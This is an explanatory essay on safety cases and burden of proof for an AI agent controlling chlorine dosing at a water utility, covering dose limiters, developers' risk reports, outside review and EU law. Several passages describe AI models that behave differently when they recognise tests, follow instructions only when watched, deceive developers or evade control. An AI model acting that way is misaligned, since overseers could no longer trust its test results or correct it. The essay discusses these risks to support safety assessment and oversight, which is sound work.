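| Dose limiter | It misses at most one dangerous command in 100 and shares no cause of failure with the agent | Bench tests; proof of the flow calculation; wiring and calibration records | Discovery of a shared instrument; a change to the maximum dose |
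| Tested behaviour | The agent issues at most one dangerous command in 100 plant-years | Simulated storms; silent running; supervised action | A blocked command; signs that the agent behaves differently in tests |
| Operators | They find the cause before resetting a locked pump, and can run the plant by hand | Planted errors; unannounced drills | A failed drill; a cut in night staffing |
| Later changes | Nobody changes the model, tools, instructions or limiter without new evidence | Version records; access controls; the developer's promise to give notice | An unannounced update; a safeguard that somebody has switched off |

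The argument has to connect these claims to the top one. Multiplying the limiter's failure rate by the agent's rate of dangerous commands gives exactly the utility's target. But this calculation covers only overdoses that pass through the dosing pump, so the utility also needs the claim about hazards. It needs the claim about operators because resetting a locked pump without investigating gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous dose through. The claim about later changes extends the conclusion beyond the day of approval.

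Laying out the case in this way can reveal a shortage of evidence before the agent starts work. Suppose the utility's only evidence about the agent's behaviour is 30 days of silent running at 100 plants, with no dangerous proposals. That is about 8.2 plant-years. By the rule of three, the utility can be 95% confident only that the agent issues fewer than 0.37 dangerous commands per plant-year. Even with the limiter, the rate of harmful overdoses could be as high as

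0.37 × 1/100 ≈ 1/270

per plant-year, or 37 times the target. The utility would have to collect more evidence, buy a better limiter or give the agent less authority.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. To be at least 95% sure that all five are true, however the doubts overlap, the reviewer must be 99% sure of each.

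#### The weakest link

The claim about the agent's behaviour needs the most testing, but the utility knows how much. The claim about hazards is weaker because no amount of testing can show that the hazard list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps in building a critical system.

For example, after repairing a water main, crews disinfect it with strong chlorine and flush it before reopening it. An agent that schedules the work could tell the crew to reopen the main before flushing it. Customers would then drink too much chlorine even though the limiter was working, because this chlorine never went through the dosing pump.

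Once somebody thinks of this route to an overdose, the utility can require a chlorine reading before any main reopens. It could also stop the agent from scheduling that work, which would remove other, unforeseen routes. Giving the agent fewer tasks is often the easiest way to strengthen the claim about hazards.

#### Reopening the case

Most events in the table reopen only part of the case. A new flow meter affects the evidence about the limiter, but the results of the operators' drills remain valid. A new model affects more, because it may issue dangerous commands at a different rate and may have abilities that create new hazards.

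A safeguard can also stop working without anybody noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse of this kind. A safety case that included those filters would have been wrong throughout that time. The utility should therefore test its limiter regularly with a harmless dummy command to check that it is still switched on.

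### The dispute over AI developers' safety cases

Researchers have adapted the safety case to the decision to release a language model. Two influential papers are *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024). According to Clymer and colleagues, a developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced models, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

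Feakins and colleagues think that such work uses the term "safety case" but too little of the method. In their view, it lets a developer test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and conclude that the model is safe to release. An aircraft maker has to show that its engineers made careful decisions from the start of the design. Tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of that argument, and the lack of a crash in tests isn't enough to show that an aircraft is safe. The equivalent decisions for a language model include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The argument should then continue until the developer withdraws the model from use.

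Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also question this choice, asking whether a system that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when the harm reaches that level. An overdose that killed 50 of the water utility's customers would fall far below that threshold, so a developer could make a sound case that its system won't cause a catastrophe without considering waterworks at all.

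Clymer and colleagues focus on release because that is the decision a developer has to make, but note that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Developers also have to test the finished model, because they discover many of its abilities only after training. They also don't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or run pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from traditional safety engineering, agree that the company that builds the application is therefore responsible for analyzing hazards. AI developers also worry about opponents, including people who misuse a model and models that try to evade control, while traditional safety cases deal mostly with accidents.

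Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to fixed rules because developers can adapt their safeguards as the technology changes, though they accept that rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues also discuss steps before and after release.

For a utility, tests at release are not enough, because its safety also depends on the limiter, the operators and later updates. It is harder to judge whether the criticism applies to developers. Feakins and colleagues drew up an example safety case, covering models that deceive their developers and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, to show where evidence from development, deployment and later use would fit. But the example uses findings from existing research rather than assessing a particular model, so it doesn't show that the fuller method would change any real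 decision about release.

### Confirmation bias and "paper safety"

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Engineers trying to show that the water agent copes with storms may collect 200 storms in which it did. They are more likely to look for the storm in which a sensor also failed if they are trying to show that the agent doesn't cope.

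The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how badly a safety case can fail. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, recalled in a later speech that the military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–05 and got a large amount of paper that missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He called this "paper safety". Its failings, he said, included obscure language, too little input from operators, neglect of the effects of age, and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

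Long safety cases are still a problem in other industries. According to the Hazards Forum, offshore safety cases now run to 400–800 pages, and very few of the workers they should protect will read one. A waterworks could keep the main argument to a few pages and ask the night-shift operators to criticise it. They might know, for instance, that crews sometimes reopen a water main before the paperwork is finished.

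Nobody has robust evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, admit this and say that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible. Strong evidence would be hard to get. An industry that used to have one major accident a decade would need 30 years without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Its equipment, staff and laws would also change in that time. And because industries have often adopted safety cases after a disaster, they might have become more careful anyway.

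### Risk reports and outside review

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects confirmation bias to be a serious problem at AI companies. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that a company would probably go ahead even if it couldn't make a good safety case, so its staff would feel pressure to produce a flattering one. He would rather companies publish risk reports that collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views.

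Greenblatt also raises an objection to his own proposal. When evidence is scarce, a company that has to argue for safety may fail, whereas one that only reports risks can say it found no compelling evidence of any. He agrees that people should object if a company can't show that a powerful model is safe, but doubts that a weak safety case would be enough to stop its release. He suggests that a company might include a safety case in its risk report, where outsiders could criticise it. A commenter on his article doubted that a change of title would make companies more candid about extreme dangers. For a utility, whether a poor safety case has consequences depends mostly on whether the regulator can and will refuse permission.

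Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines the two approaches. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment, several with supporting claims, much as in a safety case. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

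The company also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It raised its rating of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Outside reviewers can question evidence that a company's own staff may accept too easily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's earlier report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its model could automate research, because the model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests. Such a small survey of the company's own staff is weak support for a claim about catastrophic risk.

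However, reviewers need enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

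The water utility should give its reviewer the original logs, the right to run new tests and permission to publish. It could also ask the reviewer to write a risk case, which argues that a harmful overdose will happen and explains how. A reviewer whose job is to find a route to an overdose seems more likely to think of the repaired main than one who only checks the utility's calculations. Clymer and colleagues suggest considering a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. Neither point shows that using both would be a mistake.

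### What a plant's regulator would still need

A developer's risk report can't take the place of the utility's safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A water regulator who followed the same principle would assess the agent in its plant rather than approve the language model alone.

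| The regulator's question | Anthropic's August report | What the water utility would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Anthropic's models, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | One version of the agent, with its tools, limiter, operators and plants |
| What harm could it do? | Catastrophes from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical or biological weapons | Overdosing, underdosing and loss of pressure |
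| How much risk remains? | For misalignment, a rating of "low" | A comparison with one harmful overdose in 10,000 plant-years |
| What would stop the harm? | Measures such as monitoring, isolated test environments and review of code changes | The limiter, the backup controller and trained operators |
| Who has checked the argument? | For misalignment, METR, working from the report alone, and Anthropic's own model Claude | A reviewer with access to the logs and the plants |

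The kind of failure differs too. Anthropic's pilot of this type of report focused on sabotage, which it distinguished from hallucination, in which a model produces false information. Anthropic also said it wasn't arguing that it had achieved a predetermined level of risk. The water agent could order a dangerous dose because it misread a work order, and a model that poses very little risk of sabotage could still make that mistake too often for a waterworks.

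The developer's report can still strengthen or weaken parts of the utility's case. Anthropic's doubts about evaluation awareness are a reason to trust the agent's test results less. A change in its rating from "very low" to "low" is a reason to reopen any claim that relied on the earlier rating. The report may also leave out a risk that matters to the utility. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that no company had explicitly discussed misalignment spreading while its models were in use, except Anthropic in its report on Claude Mythos. If the water agents at 100 plants shared a memory, a bad plan that one of them stored there could reach the rest, so the utility would need to assess that risk itself.

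Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would most help people who build applications with it. The water utility would benefit from knowing how often the model misreads technical instructions, how much its behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and how much notice the developer will give before an update. The developer can answer all three questions better than the utility can.

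## Whether developers or deployers should have to prove safety

A utility that asks a developer how often its model misreads technical instructions may get no answer. Whether the utility may then use the agent anyway depends on the burden of proof, which covers four separate questions:

- Who must produce the evidence?
- Who must persuade the decision maker?
- How strong must the proof be?
- What happens if the proof falls short?

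Different parties can be responsible for different parts of proving safety. The developer might have to provide test results for the model, while the utility has to persuade the regulator. The regulator might demand 95% confidence that harmful overdoses occur less than once in 10,000 plant-years, and limit the agent to giving advice until the utility can show this.

### What the default decides

When evidence is scarce, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the water utility's only evidence is its 30 days of silent running, in which the agent proposed nothing dangerous. If the utility had to prove that the agent stayed within its allowance of dangerous commands, it would fail, because so short a record can't rule out a much higher rate, and the agent would be kept out. If a regulator had to prove that the agent exceeded the allowance, the agent would be let in, because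 the regulator would have no dangerous proposals to point to.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) rejects the default of "safe unless proven unsafe" for the most powerful AI systems. It argues that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that didn't show the ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting.

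A default can also discourage poor record-keeping, since a company might otherwise do better in court by recording less. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when an agent's logs are missing or self-serving, a court could infer that the full record would have counted against whoever controlled the logging, or could shift the burden of proof to that party.

A standard of proof needs both a limit on the risk and a required level of confidence that the risk is below it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk. Its examples range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for to 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. It gives no period for these limits, although 1 in 100,000 a year is a much weaker limit than 1 in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. The nuclear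 precedent it cites does include a period. American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, which is also the water utility's target. The required confidence affects how much evidence is needed. The utility would need 30,000 failure-free plant-years to show with 95% confidence that it met its target, but only about 6,900 with 50% confidence.

### The case for the developer

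The developer has evidence that nobody else can collect. Wasil and colleagues say a regulator could ask for evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training. A utility deploying the model can test its outputs but usually can't inspect the rest.

Wasil and colleagues describe a test that depends on this access. Two models behave identically on a set of tasks, but one has learned to follow instructions and the other has learned to follow them only when the evaluator seems attentive. The developer has to tell them apart using tools that examine their internal workings. In a harder version, the developer has to sort 100 models without knowing how many are deceptive. A utility that uses its model over the internet couldn't attempt either version.

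The developer can also repair a fault for every customer at once, and it may be the only party able to notice it. Suppose a flaw in the model causes a dangerous command once in 1,000 plant-years. A utility with 100 plants would see this about once a decade and might put it down to bad luck. If 100 such utilities used the model and reported their incidents, the developer would see about ten cases a year.

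In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that courts tend to focus on the person nearest the injury, such as a doctor or driver, who often has no real control over the underlying risk. At a waterworks, that person would be the operator who approved the chemical dose. Segal therefore wants liability to fall on whoever can best observe and govern risk across the whole system.

Bengio and colleagues add that governments may be unable to build the necessary expertise quickly, while developers already know their own systems well. They point out that companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already have to make safety cases. Governments would still set the limits on risk, employ outside auditors, and hold developers liable if their safety claims proved false.

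*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer now chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. This lets the developer decide which risks society should tolerate. The objection is strong against letting developers write their own rules, but weaker against the proposals from Bengio and Wasil, in which regulators set the limits.

Even a developer whose only role is to produce evidence can avoid looking for bad news. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a developer testing whether its model could help hackers. If the test shows that it could, and the developer can't prevent that use, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that hackers can use. It would be better off not finding out, so the essay recommends that outsiders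 lead such tests. A developer might be similarly reluctant to test its model on chlorine dosing, because a bad result could cost it more than the water industry's business is worth.

### The case for the deployer

A developer can't show that its model is safe in general, however much it knows about the model, because safety depends on the use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff. The most important safeguard there may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it, so no single test of the robot could cover both settings.

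Engineers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one at each rear wheel, or one at every wheel, so the engineers had to analyse every arrangement, when analysing one actual car would have been simpler. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

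The model may also lack the information it needs to recognise a dangerous request. AI as Normal Technology notes that a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one because the harm is in a linked web page that the model never sees. Similarly, the command "open valve 12" may be routine at one waterworks but flood a pump room at another. The paper's argument mainly concerns deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents.

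A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its use. That seems right for the water agent, because only the utility can find out what valve 12 does, while a model that confuses milligrams with grams is a hazard in any plant.

The deployer also chooses the agent's permissions and can refuse to use it. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a financial firm with its own compliance team is better placed than a model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law. A water utility likewise knows the rules and hazards of its own industry.

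However, knowing the plant isn't enough to prove that an agent is safe to use there. A small rural utility may know every pump it owns but employ nobody who can assess a language model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests judging a party's responsibility by its access to information such as safety tests, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its resources. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that rules aimed at deployers can shift the work to organisations without the means or the incentive to do it well.

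These arguments support placing the burdens of production and persuasion on different parties. The utility should have to persuade the regulator, because the claim concerns its plant. The developer and the integrator should have to produce the evidence about the model and the agent that only they can supply. If the developer refuses, the utility's case fails, which gives the utility a reason to buy from another developer. That pressure won't work if only a few developers make suitable models and all of them refuse. The regulator would then need to demand the evidence from the developers directly.

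### Costs of demanding too much proof

A heavy burden of proof can delay an agent that would have prevented accidents. Suppose operators cause two harmful overdoses per 10,000 plant-years and an agent would cause 0.95. Keeping the agent out of 1,000 plants would then lead to about one extra overdose every ten years. That harm is real, but small compared with what a bad agent could do in the same plants. Delay does more harm where the existing system fails often, as it does on the roads.

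Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that early use of an AI system helps to improve later versions, but that the developer can't charge today's customers for that future benefit. Imposing liability too readily could therefore also delay or stop development that would have helped the public. He suggests that society should bear part of the risk in some cases.

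The usual reply to the complaint about delay is that the burden of proof needn't block all use until the proof is complete. The agent can do useful work during a staged trial, and the decision maker can compare it with the present system instead of an absolute limit. But if society is to bear part of the risk of an early agent, it would be unfair for that part to fall only on the customers of the first waterworks to use it. A public compensation fund would spread the cost more fairly.

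Demanding proof may also favour large firms, because much of the cost is fixed. The 30,000 simulated plant-years would cost a utility $2.6 million, which is $26,000 a plant if it owns 100 plants but the full $2.6 million if it owns one. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* makes a related argument about lawsuits over users' misuse of AI, warning that heavy liability could limit AI development to the richest companies. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make fixed costs less of a problem.

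*Mapping AI Policy* explains why regulators should care about this effect. The legal scholar Tim Wu has argued that concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. If he is right, a burden meant to strengthen oversight could eventually weaken it. The paper also notes that concentration helps regulators by leaving them fewer companies to watch.

Bengio and colleagues would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and concentrate scrutiny on the few most powerful systems. They also expect safety to be easier to prove for less capable systems. This would help small developers, but not a small integrator that builds its water agent on one of the most powerful models. That company would gain more if it could reuse the developer's evidence about the model and test only what it had added.

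### The cheapest way to prevent three failures

Economists who study accident law often place responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. *Mapping AI Policy* calls this a useful starting point but shows how people can disagree about who that party is. For example, when a user relies on false medical information from an AI system, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it.

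The test gives clearer answers for specific failures at a waterworks.

Suppose the model sometimes mistakes milligrams for grams. The developer could fix this for £500,000, while each utility would spend £20,000 finding the fault and working around it. With 100 utilities, the workarounds would cost £2 million, so the developer should fix the model. With ten, they would cost £200,000, so the utilities would be the least-cost avoiders. Herbosch generally regards the developer as the least-cost avoider of model faults, because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. The utility should keep its dose limiter in either case.

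**Excessive permissions.** The utility can easily give the agent a password that works only on the pump schedules, whereas the developer doesn't know which passwords the utility has issued. But the utility can choose narrow permissions only if the integrator's software offers them. If that software won't run without full access to the plant, the integrator can prevent the problem most easily. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility similarly, making the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the authorised scope and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings.

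The developer should have to notify the utility of model updates, since this takes only an email. Without notice, the utility would have to keep repeating its tests to find out whether the model had changed, and might still miss a change in a situation it hadn't tested. Once notified, the utility can most easily prevent harm by reducing the agent's authority until it has new evidence that the agent is safe. It would be easier still for everyone if the developer kept the old version available while customers tested the new one.

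An operator at the waterworks can reject a bad dose with one click, but that doesn't make the operator the least-cost avoider of all three failures. Segal's criticism of the test applies here. Recognising the bad dose among hundreds of good ones is hard, and the operator can't correct the model, the permissions or the update.

The test can also reward a party for giving up control. *Governing AI Agents* raises the concern that if liability depends on how much control an operator exercises, the operator could avoid liability by exercising none. A regulator should therefore ask what each party could reasonably have controlled. Similarly, a developer that never tested its model on technical units shouldn't benefit from having no results to disclose.

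### The division in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles is "validated deployment", which means testing an agent and setting the conditions for its release according to its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. The companion report divides this work among three parties:

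- Agent developers build the test environments and the methods of grading, and they test the agent's behaviour instead of relying on the model's benchmark scores.
- Deployers set the criteria for their own setting, including how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it.
- Third-party evaluators independently check whether the agent meets those criteria, in changing, realistic environments.

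An "agent developer" in this scheme is usually an integrator, because the report treats the companies that train the underlying models separately. For the water agent, the integrator would build the simulated storms, and the utility would set the limit of one dangerous command in 100 plant-years. An outside evaluator would then run the agent through storms that the integrator had not seen.

Other principles in the companion report assign duties consistent with the cheapest-preventer test. Integrators should limit permissions to the current task, and deployers should decide which further actions need fresh authorisation. Model developers should signal important changes such as retraining, which would prompt deployers to recheck the agent's credentials.

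The division helps establish who produces the evidence, but the principle of validated deployment doesn't settle whom the deployer must persuade, how confident the evaluator must be, or whether the agent must stay out if the evidence is inconclusive. Letting deployers set their own criteria also invites the objection that *The Conscience Fallacy* raises against developers. A utility that saves money on electricity has a reason to choose a lenient limit, so in a critical environment the regulator should set or approve that limit. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory, and it is better read as an account of emerging practice than as a finished set of rules.

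### A burden that rises with the agent's range of action

Zhu and Cai argue that as agents leave tightly bounded physical settings, the burden of proof should rise faster than the range of actions they can take. Their broader criterion, "justified delegation", covers the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent, stays within its authority, reveals its results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. They describe it as a guide to judgement, not a measured law, and give no formula for how fast the burden should rise.

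The number of tool combinations to test grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with four tools has six pairs that might be dangerous in combination, while an agent with eight has 28. If testers ran 300 scenarios for each pair, going from four tools to eight would raise the total from 1,800 scenarios to 8,400. The number of three-tool combinations would rise from four to 56.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor basis for setting the burden of proof, because control of a single valve might add a lot of danger while a weather feed adds almost none. An integrator could also evade a rule based on that number by replacing ten narrow tools with one that runs any command.

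A better measure is how much harm a new action could do if no protective layer stopped it. With the dose limiter, the utility needs 300 failure-free plant-years instead of 30,000. But if the utility also let the agent schedule repairs to water mains, the limiter couldn't stop the chlorine released when a crew reopened a disinfected main too soon. That one extra task would raise the requirement about a hundredfold, back to roughly 30,000 plant-years. Most of that increase would disappear if the utility physically prevented crews from reopening a main until an independent instrument showed a safe chlorine level.

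The burden of proof can rise much faster than the agent's range of action, as Zhu and Cai recommend, but it can also fall when engineers limit the harm the agent can cause. This gives utilities a reason to invest in protective layers instead of ever longer tests.

An agent with more authority should also face more independent review and stricter consequences when evidence is missing. McDermid and colleagues report that in established industries, scrutiny is generally more independent where the potential for harm is greater. The utility might review an advisory agent itself but need an outside evaluator before letting an agent act alone. If a test report is missing, the advisory agent might have its next upgrade delayed, while the agent acting alone might have its authority suspended.

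For a water agent that acts alone, the evidence could be divided as follows.

| Evidence | Who can produce it | Who must rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and known model faults | Developer | Integrator, utility, regulator |
| Tests of the model, including whether it recognises tests | Developer; outside evaluators with access to the model | Integrator, utility, regulator |
| Notice of model updates | Developer | Integrator, utility |
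| Tests of the complete agent with its tools and instructions | Integrator; outside evaluators | Utility, regulator |
| Record of the agent's permissions | Integrator for what the software allows; utility for what it has granted | Outside evaluators, regulator |
| Hazard analysis of the plant | Utility, with its operators | Integrator, outside evaluators, regulator |
| Bench tests and proof for the dose limiter | Limiter's manufacturer; utility's engineers | Utility, regulator |
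| Logs from the staged trial | Utility, using the integrator's logging software | Developer, integrator, outside evaluators, regulator |
| Results of operator drills | Utility | Regulator |
| Incidents at other plants | Other utilities, with the developer or regulator combining their reports | Every utility that uses the model |

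## How law and contracts now divide the burden

From December 2027, European law will require someone to produce part of this evidence before an agent like the water utility's starts work. Until then, and in most places outside Europe, who bears the burden depends mainly on contracts and on what an injured person can prove in court.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The water agent's provider would normally be the integrator. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, high-risk systems include those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

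Before selling such a system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. It must also write technical documentation showing that the system complies. For critical infrastructure, the provider makes this assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, creates a code for outside assessors who are competent in agentic AI, but the integrator of a water agent would not have to hire one. National authorities can demand the documentation and order corrections. The integrator therefore has the burden of persuasion, but it may not have to persuade anyone until an authority asks for the documentation.

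The Act also sets no numerical limit on risk. It requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, so one integrator could set its limit at one harmful overdose per 10,000 plant-years and another at one per 1,000. Technical standards are late but should eventually narrow that choice.

Their lateness is one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk duties. For critical infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

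Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so an integrator that sells one water agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. If public authorities are the intended users, as at a city-owned waterworks, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the agent's language model would probably count as a significant change, though a small update might not. The exemption therefore gives the integrator a reason to keep an old model in service, even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

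### Whether the water agent is a safety component

Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The utility's agent would probably qualify even though it is meant to cut the electricity bill, because a wrong chlorine dose can injure people.

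The integrator could argue that the Act's duties don't apply because the dose limiter prevents the danger. The European Commission's draft examples give this some support, since they exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. However, the gas tool only analyses data, while the water agent commands the pumps, and the limiter doesn't prevent underdosing. If the argument succeeded, the integrator would avoid the Act's duties because of a device that the Act doesn't cover.

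Other draft examples are hard to reconcile. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is a safety component, but one that predicts power cuts and warns the control room is not. A system that detects anomalies in power grid data counts as a safety component if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check. The same software could do both. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because its link to harm is not direct, though it accepts that the system's errors could disrupt the electricity supply.

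The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway". An agent that only advises on pump repairs would probably not be classified as high-risk. The integrator couldn't avoid that classification for a dosing agent by splitting it into an adviser and a separate program that acts on the advice, because the draft guidelines treat such a combination as one system (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission published the draft in May, before the amended definition became law, and invited comments until 23 July (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The examples may therefore change, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

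### When the utility becomes the provider

A utility that only uses the agent has lighter duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. None of these duties requires the utility to prove beforehand that the agent is safe at its plants. The Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but exempts critical infrastructure.

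The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. To support its safety case, the utility needs 300 plant-years without a dangerous command. If it deleted logs after the legal minimum, it would never have more than 50 plant-years of logs from its 100 plants.

If the utility bought a general office agent and connected it to the chlorine pumps, it would become the agent's provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats anyone as the provider if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, put their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modify one. The utility would then have to assess the agent and document its safety, even though it built none of it.

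The original provider must help, and under the July amendments this includes supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These make up much of the evidence that a utility can't produce itself. Once the duty applies, a provider that refuses can be fined.

But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that ignored such a ban would take on all the provider's duties without any right to the evidence it needed to meet them. Perhaps the utility should then use the agent only for office work. Still, the exception rewards a company for writing a prohibition instead of investigating how its product fails.

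Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot rely on a sentence in its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses if its advertising or examples promote them. If it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system itself counts as high-risk and the company remains its provider. DLA Piper (2026) instead emphasises that the user of a general-purpose tool decides what it is for and may take on the provider's duties. Either reading can be right, depending on the seller's documents, so a utility should read the advertising as well as the contract.

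An integrator that builds a water agent on someone else's model is in a better position, because Article 25 also requires it and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The exception for companies that ban high-risk use appears in a different paragraph, and it is unclear whether a model developer could rely on it here. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

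Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to give integrators documentation of what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the Union. The documentation could help with the water agent's safety case, but it describes the model in general and doesn't cover valve 12.

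### Claims after somebody is hurt

Injured customers rely on a different kind of law, which is changing in Europe this month. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985.

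As the legal news site Mondaq explains, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Suppose an overdose puts a customer in hospital and she sues the integrator. She has no access to the agent's logs and couldn't interpret them without help. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the integrator to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the integrator refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

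The court also presumes a defect in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The integrator may rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

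These rules make her task far easier than a regulator's. She has to show that the agent lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. She doesn't have to estimate whether its rate exceeds one in 10,000 plant-years, and one overdose would be weak evidence of that. The integrator's safety case might help the integrator defend itself against her claim, but it might help her instead if it lists the hazard that injured her and no precaution against it.

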